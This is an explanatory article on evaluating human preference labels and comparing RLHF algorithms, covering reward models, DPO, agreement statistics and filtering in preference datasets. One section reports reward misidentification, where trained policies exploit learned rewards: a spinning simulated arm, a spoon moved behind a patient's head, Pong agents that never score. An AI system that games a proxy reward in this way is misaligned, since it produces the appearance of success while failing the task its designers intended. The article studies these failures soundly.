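# Evaluating human labels and comparing algorithms in learning from human preferences

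## What is being evaluated when a system learns from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on a task that nobody can fully specify. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a hand-written formula called the reward scores its actions. This works well for video games, which already keep score. It works much less well for cooking or conversation, because people can recognize a good omelette or a good answer but cannot write a formula for one. In RLHF, people instead compare two attempts and say which is better, and the machine learns what to aim for from many of these comparisons.

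Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to two groups who worked independently in 2011 and called it preference-based reinforcement learning. It has since spread from simulated robots and Atari games to language models, most prominently ChatGPT.

Anyone who builds a system that learns from human preferences needs to check whether the human judgements are good and which learning algorithm uses them best. In simulated robotics and games, experimenters have a hand-written score for the task, called the ground-truth reward. They hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to evaluate the result. Language models have no such score, so people again judge the results, or another language model does.

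### From one label to a trained policy

The labeller is the person who judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed labellers pairs of segments, clips of the agent's behaviour one or two seconds long. The labellers chose one segment, called the two equally good, or said they couldn't be compared. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

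The preference label is the recorded judgement, which the software stores as two weights: (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The software discards "cannot compare" answers. This removes the hardest pairs before training, so the finished dataset can look cleaner than the judging that produced it.

Next, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict the labels. It scores each moment of behaviour and adds up the scores over a segment. Write R(A) and R(B) for the totals of segments A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns them into the probability that a labeller prefers A:

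$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players gives the odds of a win. Training then adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the two weights in the label, the loss on one pair is:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

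Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a labeller picks A is about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B, and training changes the scores much more in the second case. For a tie, the loss is 0.81, and training pulls the two scores together, since the loss on a tie is lowest when they are equal.

Labellers also make careless mistakes, and the plain formula penalizes these too heavily. With a score gap of 10, it gives the "wrong" answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one careless click produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the same click produces a loss of about 3.

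In the last step, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, which is the agent itself, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Labellers then judge some segments of the agent's new behaviour, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

For language models, two answers to the same prompt take the place of the two segments, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. The loss is the same. Developers usually fit the reward model once, to a fixed set of labels. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, adjusts the language model to raise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

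Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the language model on the labelled pairs themselves, with this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and s(y) is the score that the loss implies for an answer y. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the starting one. When training starts, the two models are identical, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred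 answer's probability, measured relative to the starting model, increases compared with the rejected answer's.

PPO and DPO, in these standard forms, both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a single score per answer explains people's choices. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways in which people's preferences violate this assumption: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes cyclic, and have several dimensions. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that labellers differ from one another and that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of labeller are in the pool. If votes on a pair of answers split evenly, for example, the fitted scores are equal whether everybody was indifferent or two camps held firm and opposite views.

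### Where to measure, and why the measurements come apart

An evaluator can measure the quality of the labels, the reward model, or the policy. To assess labels, the evaluator checks whether labellers agree with one another or with a reference such as the ground-truth reward. The usual measure for a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks the same way as the label. To assess a policy, the evaluator runs it on the task and scores its performance.

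A policy can fail even when the labels are correct and the reward model predicts them accurately. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) has the clearest example. In one of its tasks, Reacher, a simulated arm moves its tip to a target. The 52,326 labels came directly from the ground-truth reward, so they were correct by construction. The reward model ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward.

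What the arm had learned to do was fold up and spin very fast. The reinforcement learning step was not at fault, because the reward model gave the spinning policy 45.0 points and the competent one 3.4. Two other tasks went wrong in the same way:

| Task | Reward model accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
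| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training clips, so a spoon that was further back was also closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward being further back, and the policy therefore carried the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The held-out pairs could not reveal this error because they came from the same pool of clips as the training pairs, while a policy in training produces behaviour outside that pool.

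These experiments used a fixed batch of labels, which is the harshest condition. Fresh labels on the policy's new behaviour can correct the reward model's errors. When Christiano and colleagues instead trained the reward model for Pong only on clips from the start of training, some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

In language models, problems can arise one step earlier, between the labels and the reward model, because developers build the reward model on top of an existing language model and some of that model's leanings survive. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama leaned towards words of agency (roughly, personal achievement), while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words of communion (roughly, ties with others). More preference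 data narrowed the gap. In one family of reward models, a striking gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences, though that family is designed to preserve much of the base model.

An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Accuracy measures whether the reward model puts answers in the right order, but not how far apart it scores them. A model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order, is perfectly accurate but gives the policy almost no gradient to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a set amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the rewards, taken over the answers the policy is likely to give, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold.

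Razin and colleagues also proved that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one. The proof assumes a simplified policy and exact gradients, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the role of variance. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so its quality depends partly on the policy it trains.

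*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models to test whether more accurate reward models produce bigger improvements. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A corrected accuracy measure, which discounts mistakes unlikely to mislead the policy, usually did better but also did not exceed 0.4. One limitation is that the "ground truth" was itself a reward model, held back from training, though the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

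Part of the explanation is that some reward model errors help training. Shang and colleagues describe a case where the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and bad ones −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, training on the correct rewards moves it towards that answer, and progress stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

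Kaufmann and colleagues recommend evaluating the reward model and the policy together, and note that a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward model. That seems right, with the policy's performance as the deciding measurement. Measuring label quality and reward model accuracy is useful mainly for finding out why a policy failed. DPO makes this diagnosis a little harder because it has no separate reward model to inspect. However, the ratios in its loss imply a score for every answer, and an evaluator can check those scores against held-out labels.

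### Normalised return

In simulated tasks the usual mark for a policy is its return, the total ground-truth reward it collects. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, divide by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the policy trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward}}$$

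A policy that collects 720 points where the comparison policy collects 900 has a normalised return of 0.8. This value can exceed 1. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels beat the one trained on the game's own score.

Normalised return can be misleading. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) average the ratio over every training step, so a slow learner scores lower than a fast one even if both end with the same return. Their figures cannot be compared with those for finished policies. The ratio also ranks policies wrongly when returns are negative, because worse policies score higher. On Reacher, Tien and colleagues' spinning arm had a true return of −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the competent policy.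 Its normalised return is therefore almost 8, although it fails nine times in ten.

The ground-truth reward may also count things a labeller cannot see. The standard robot tasks penalise large joint torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because torques do not show up in a video clip. If an experimenter leaves such terms in, even a labeller who judges the clips correctly will be scored as making some mistakes.

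### Four gaps in the evidence from people

Most research on preference learning in control tasks replaces nearly all human labelling with a simulated labeller, a program that picks whichever segment earned more ground-truth reward. This saves a lot of human time. Christiano and colleagues needed between half an hour and five hours of it for each training run. Comparing two algorithms on five games, with ten runs of each algorithm per game, takes 100 runs, or 500 hours of labelling at five hours a run. Researchers cannot simply reuse the labels, because each policy produces its own clips for people to judge.

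Metcalf and colleagues argue that even the studies that included people did not evaluate human labels systematically. These studies did not compare algorithms on human labels, since they usually tested only the newly proposed method with people. They also did not examine how people label or compare algorithms under both human and simulated labels. The latter comparison would show whether a ranking obtained with simulated labels still holds when people do the judging.

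In the founding study, by Christiano and colleagues, each curve for simulated labels is an average of three or five runs, while each curve for human labels is a single run. One of the researchers provided the human labels for two of the robot tasks.

The complaint is slightly too strong when applied to the whole field. *Preference Transformer* (2023) tests several methods with both human and simulated labels, measures how often the two agree, and warns that evaluation on simulated labels can mislead. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also tests several algorithms with both, and one of them did far worse with simulated labels than with human ones. Metcalf and colleagues' own experiment trains with a single preference-learning algorithm, so it addresses the first and third gaps but not the other two.

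Recent practice has not changed much. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only simulated labels, and human labels appear in an appendix. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the table of human results covers only the new method, which averages 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with simulated ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests human labels on one task, with five volunteers, 400 labels and one rival algorithm. The volunteers also saw each segment's cumulative reward above the clip, as "a soft reference", so it is hard to know how independent their labels were of that reward.

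The discussion below follows Metcalf and colleagues' four gaps, starting with the labels. Evaluating human judgements systematically first requires a way to measure how far two labellers agree.

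## How is agreement between labellers measured, and what does a score mean?

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label:

$$A_o = \frac{\text{pairs on which both give the same label}}{\text{pairs that both labelled}}$$

If two people label the same 100 pairs and match on 73 of them, their agreement rate is 73%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites a 73% agreement rate for people judging answers to general instructions.

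Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare because some matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the number of labels and how often each is used. Two people who label by flipping coins will match on about half the items. If they choose at random among three equally likely labels, they will match on about a third. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people who each use one label 95% of the time. They would match on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly lower than chance.

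### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of pairs to which the first and second labeller, respectively, give label k. Suppose each labeller picks answer A on half the pairs and answer B on the other half. Chance agreement is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23/0.5 = 0.46. If each picks A on 80% of the pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 73% gives a kappa of 0.05/0.32, or about 0.16.

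With preference labels, this drop can result from the order in which the answers are shown, because "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen. If an experimenter always puts the stronger model's answer first, labellers choose A most of the time and kappa falls. Shuffling the order brings the labels back to about half and half, and kappa to 0.46. If the order was already random and both labellers still chose A 80% of the time, they probably share a habit of favouring the first answer, and the low kappa is a useful warning. A report of kappa should therefore state how the experimenters ordered the answers and coded the labels.

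*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives a real example of the gap between percent agreement and kappa, though it compares two software classifiers instead of two people. The classifiers, which flagged controversial questions, agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was 0.09. Nearly all the agreement was on questions that neither flagged.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers such low scores a fault in kappa and proposes a replacement, AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of one label. Gwet reasons that people guess on only some items, and that very lopsided labels suggest they rarely guess. In the 80/20 case above, AC1 is 0.60, higher than the 0.46 for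 evenly split labels.

In one of Gwet's examples, two raters both say "yes" to 118 of 125 cases and disagree on the other seven, so they never both say "no". Their agreement is 94%, AC1 is 0.94, and Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Artstein and Poesio defend such low scores because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. That seems the better view when the rare label matters, as with safety violations. The choice makes little difference when labellers compare two answers in random order, since AC1 and pi give the same result when the labels split evenly. AC1 is a useful second figure when labels are lopsided, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing it with kappa or applying kappa's verbal grades to it.

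Those grades are arbitrary. Artstein and Poesio report that in a medical convention, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as "moderate", while content analysts want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. For two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.8 corresponds to 90% agreement and 0.67 to about 84%, so 73% agreement falls below both of the content analysts' thresholds.

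Labels with a low kappa can still be useful for training. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from unreliable labels if the disagreements were random, and had trouble with quite reliable labels if the disagreements followed a pattern.

### More labellers and finer scales

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. That is too crude for a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Weighted kappa charges more for larger disagreements, and the quadratic version charges by the square of the distance between the labels:

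$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_i\, q_j}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

K is the number of steps on the scale, and $o_{ij}$ is the share of pairs on which one labeller chose step i and the other chose step j. On a five-step scale, a one-step disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a complete reversal.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more labellers when every item has the same number of labels. For each item, it takes the share of labeller pairs that agree, so a 2–1 vote counts as one-third agreement. It then averages these shares over all items. Chance agreement is estimated from all the labellers' pooled labels.

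Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of labellers and any chosen measure of distance between labels. For unordered categories, it almost equals Fleiss' kappa. Alpha also allows missing labels, so it suits crowdsourced preference data, where each person usually labels only part of the set. Kraus and Kroll used it in a survey where 80 people each judged ten of 50 questions.

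### Ties and "cannot tell"

How an experimenter counts ties can change the score more than the choice of statistic does. Suppose two labellers judge 100 pairs, and each chooses A 40 times, B 40 times and a tie 20 times. They choose the same answer on 60 pairs and opposite answers on 8. Both call a tie on 8 pairs, and on the remaining 24 one calls a tie while the other picks a side. The same labels give all of these scores:

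| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A third label, no partial credit | 68% | 0.50 |
| Coin flip to break each tie | 76% | 0.52 |
| Half credit for a tie against a choice | 80% | 0.58 |
| Quadratic weights (three-quarters credit) | 86% | 0.65 |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 88% | 0.76 |

Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, found this pattern in real labels. Five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and alpha was 0.47 with ties included. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. Where both picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68.

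Dropping ties makes the labellers look better by removing the pairs they found hard. Dropping them is reasonable if the learning algorithm does the same, but researchers should report how many pairs remain. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, keeps ties because indifference is a real finding in that setting. It also notes that frequent ties can inflate raw agreement.

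A tie is a judgement that the two answers are equal, whereas "cannot tell" means the labeller has not judged them. Because "cannot tell" has no natural place between A and B, weighted kappa is unsuitable for it. An experimenter can treat it as a missing label, which alpha allows, or as a separate category, but should in either case report the share of "cannot tell" labels with the score.

### From agreement to an error rate

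Agreement and error are different quantities, but a simple model connects them. Suppose each pair has a correct answer and two labellers err independently, each with probability e. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_o = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A_o - 1}}{2}$$

For 73% agreement, the error rate e is about 0.16. A labeller who knew the answer to 68% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the other 32% would have the same error rate.

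This puts a ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. Even a model that always chose the correct answer would match only about 84% of single labels, so one that matches 80% is only about four points below the ceiling. A reward model can also match people more often than they match one another without being a better judge, because either person's mistakes can make two people's labels differ. If the reference is the majority vote of three such labellers, the ceiling rises to about 93%.

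*TripScore* (2025) applies a version of this calculation with three possible labels to travel plans. Pairs of labellers agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each labeller was right 83.9% of the time. The model matched 60.3% of human labels, which the paper converts into 68.9% agreement with the hidden true labels, or 82% of the human level. The paper checks the calculation by comparing the predicted and observed rates at which all three labellers agree, and they are close. This check would be useless with only two possible labels, because the average agreement between pairs of labellers would then determine the three-way rate.

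Small samples make the estimate imprecise. With 100 independent pairs, 73% agreement has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the implied error rate could be from 10% to 23%. The formula also assumes that the labellers are equally accurate, but a perfect labeller paired with one who is right 73% of the time would produce the same agreement.

### Where the calculation fails

Shared mistakes make labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose 10% of the pairs contain a fluent but false answer that fools every labeller. If overall agreement is 73%, each labeller must err independently on about 18% of the other pairs. The true label error rate is then about 27%, rather than the 16% that the same agreement would imply if all errors were independent. A reward model that always chose the correct answer would match about 73% of the labels, while a worse one that chose the fluent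 false answers but was otherwise correct would score higher, matching about 83%.

Strict instructions can produce the same problem. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose rules were so detailed that the labellers agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The calculation fails in a different way when labellers want different things. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer on 46% of the pairs, while on the other 54% half the people want the shorter answer and half want the more detailed one. Two randomly chosen people agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of the pairs. Nobody has made a mistake, yet the formula gives an error rate of 16%. The ceiling is wrong too, because no reward model that gives everyone the same ranking can match more than 73% of these labels on average.

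These examples are close to the two ends of a general range. Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A on a given pair, and let u = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. If labellers are random draws from the pool, then

$$\text{agreement} = \text{average of } \frac{1+u^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best possible match} = \text{average of } \frac{1+u}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% means that the average of u² is 0.46. The average of u can then be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.68, so the ceiling is between 73% and the familiar 84%.

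More labels per pair narrow the range. With five labellers, independent errors at a rate of 16% would produce 3–2 votes on about 18% of the pairs, while the two camps in the example would produce them on about 34%. An experimenter who estimates the ceiling this way should not test the reward model on the same labels, because the estimate will partly reflect their noise. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's labellers into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring the model. If a model still scores above the ceiling, the paper treats this as a sign of an error, such as leaked test labels, rather than of superhuman performance.

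Five labels still can't show whether a split vote reflects mistakes or differences in taste. Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding by the type of task. They treat disagreement about how often a name appears in a document as noise, but would keep disagreement about whether a sentence is sexist, because it partly reflects people's beliefs. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers filtered workers by agreement in 2022, while Anthropic's researchers did not filter them that year and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

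A third possibility is that the labeller had no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference, and that the field lacks tools to tell where a given label falls in that range.

### Other checks on labellers

Agreement compares different people. Other checks compare a labeller with an expert, an obvious answer or the labeller's own earlier judgement, and they catch different problems:

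| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled test items | Errors, including ones that most labellers share | The expert's own errors; it also penalises legitimate differences in taste |
| Attention checks with an obvious answer | Carelessness and misunderstood instructions | Poor judgement on hard pairs |
| Repeated items | Guessing and changes of mind | A steady bias or misunderstanding |
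| Split-half reliability | Whether the overall result would survive a new sample | Errors in single labels and biases common to both halves |

Expert items are the best of these when a pair has a correct answer, for example when one answer contains a false date. They work less well for matters of taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that companies rely too heavily on expert checks for preference labels, and propose monitoring whether labellers are consistent with themselves. Labellers don't need to share the expert's preferences to pass this check, but a labeller who always picks the longer answer would also pass.

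Attention checks are easy to add but catch only the least attentive labellers. Kraus and Kroll excluded six of their 86 participants for failing one. Someone who guesses will pass a single two-option check half the time, but will pass four such checks only one time in 16.

Split-half reliability is the easiest measure to misread. Ai and colleagues repeatedly divided their data into random halves, estimated from each half how much people liked four positions for an advertisement, and compared the results. Reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they did not. These values apply to averages over many judgements, and Ai and colleagues say they are not a ceiling on human performance. If 60% of people prefer A, large surveys will repeatedly find that majority, although two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time.

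### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When several people label the same pairs, their pattern of agreement can reveal who is more accurate, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, then twice the agreement rate minus one is the product of two personal scores, each equal to twice that person's accuracy minus one. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ann's score is therefore

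$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. It does assume that they are better than chance, because three people who were wrong equally often would produce the same agreement rates.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records. It gives each labeller a table of how often they choose each label when each possible answer is correct, so it can represent someone who overuses ties as well as someone who is simply careless. The computer usually starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item, then repeats two steps:

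1. It estimates each labeller's table by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
2. It recalculates the probability of each answer, using those tables to weight the labels.

It stops when the estimates settle. In the second step, the probability that t is the correct answer to an item is

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common answer t is overall, $y_j$ is the label from labeller j, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the chance that this labeller gives that label when t is correct.

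The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which two people choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The chances of those labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if category 1 is correct, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 if category 2 is. Category 1 is correct for 20% of items and category 2 for 80%. Multiplying each category's share by its three label chances gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so category 1 has only an 11% chance of being correct. Even if both categories were equally common, it would have a 34% chance. The third person's label outweighs the other two because that person rarely chooses category 2 by mistake.

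One extension, GLAD, also estimates how hard each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the chance of a correct label as a logistic function of the product of the labeller's ability and the item's easiness, so even able labellers are close to guessing on the hardest items.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied a Dawid–Skene model to two sets of preference labels, with ties as a third label. Average reliability was 0.646 in MultiPref, which has 227 labellers, and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. The score averages a labeller's accuracy on pairs where A is better, pairs where B is better and ties. A person who always identified the better answer but never called a tie would therefore score only 0.667, so these averages do not mean that more than a third of the labels were wrong.

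Scores for individual labellers may also be unreliable. In MultiPref, the lowest scores came mainly from people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues grouped the labels by their position in each item's list, and the six resulting scores may not correspond to six people.

Dawid–Skene also has the weaknesses of the simple error calculation. If most labellers make the same mistake, it assigns a high probability to the wrong answer and a low accuracy to the people who got it right. If 70 labellers like short answers and 30 like detailed ones, it will tend to treat the 30 as unreliable. That is useful when the instructions ask for short answers, but if the purpose is to learn what people want, it discounts the preferences of those 30.

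## How often do people agree about language model answers, and why do they differ?

Two people who compare language model answers usually agree on about half to four-fifths of the pairs. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported 73% agreement among the people who labelled its training data and 77% among a second group who had not. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, its researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs when collecting the 2022 HH-RLHF dataset. Hiring may explain part of the gap between the two companies, since only OpenAI screened labellers by agreement. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper instead reported a chance-corrected score of between 0.37 and 0.55 on AC2, a weighted version of Gwet's AC1.

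Outsiders can check very little of this. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from a few public datasets, mainly the Allen Institute for AI's MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer series.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*. Nvidia's own figures are far higher, at 0.878 in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

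Other recent studies fall between these extremes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), students relabelled some of Anthropic's pairs, and two students gave the same label 59% of the time. Experts who compared long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed on 71.4% of pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three labellers agreed on 39% of the items and exactly two agreed on another 53%.

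| Dataset | Who labelled | Labels per pair | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 people, both crowd workers and screened experts | 4 | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, ratings of each answer | About 1,000 US crowd workers | 3–5 | Equal ratings count as a tie | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same crowd workers | 3–5 | Not offered | Weighted kappa 0.49 raw, 0.88 filtered |
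| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 people, many of them specialists | 3–5 | Not offered | Weighted kappa 0.89 filtered |
| Anthropic pairs, relabelled | 33 students on a graduate course | 2 | Allowed | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Research reports | 16 experts | 3 | Few or none | 71%, Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| SocialArena | Three labellers per item | 3 | Four possible labels | 57% |

The 57% for SocialArena is a conversion: the 39% of unanimous items plus a third of the 53% with a 2–1 vote.

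### Why the figures are hard to compare

Agreement was 57% for SocialArena and 71% for the research reports, but these rates aren't directly comparable because SocialArena's labellers had four labels to choose from. If they used all four equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa would be 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the reports. Uneven use would lower SocialArena's kappa. At least two of three people agreed on 92% of the SocialArena items, but this figure makes the labels seem better than they are, because three people guessing at random would reach that level of agreement on 62.5% of items.

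In a version of MultiPref without the longest texts, 26% of the labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Wang and colleagues gave labellers no tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference because they wanted them to choose a side and look harder for differences. A forced choice prevents disagreements where one labeller reports a tie and another reports a preference. But it also makes people who see no difference pick an answer, and nobody can later tell those picks from real preferences.

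The same people judging the same answers can produce different agreement scores, depending on how their preferences are measured. HelpSteer2's labellers rated each of two answers from 1 to 5 and also stated a preference between them. Zhang and colleagues calculated preferences by subtracting one rating from the other and found a kappa of 0.389, while the stated preferences had a raw kappa of 0.489. Subtraction combines the errors in both ratings, which may explain some of the gap.

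Agreement also varies by subject. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. With the paper's 71.4% agreement rate, the best possible match to a single label is between 71% and 83%, depending on whether people disagree because of differing tastes or independent mistakes. The paper's own model scored 65.7%, so it could be anywhere from 6 to 17 points below the ceiling. The paper's conclusion that ambiguous pairs explain most of the model's remaining errors doesn't follow, because it treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels.

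### How filtering raises agreement

The high HelpSteer scores describe the labels that survived a selection. Nvidia's procedure has three main steps:

1. It collects three to five labels per pair and keeps the three that are closest to one another.
2. It drops the pair if those three still differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3.
3. Before training, it also drops pairs where the average of the three rounds to zero.

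Suppose four people give −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is removed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the first two steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and the third raised it to 0.878. The second step removed 10% of the pairs, and the third removed 22% of the remaining pairs.

The first step would produce agreement even among people who weren't reading the answers. If five people flip coins between A and B, at least three always match, so keeping the closest three gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale and with fewer labellers, but it still raises agreement.

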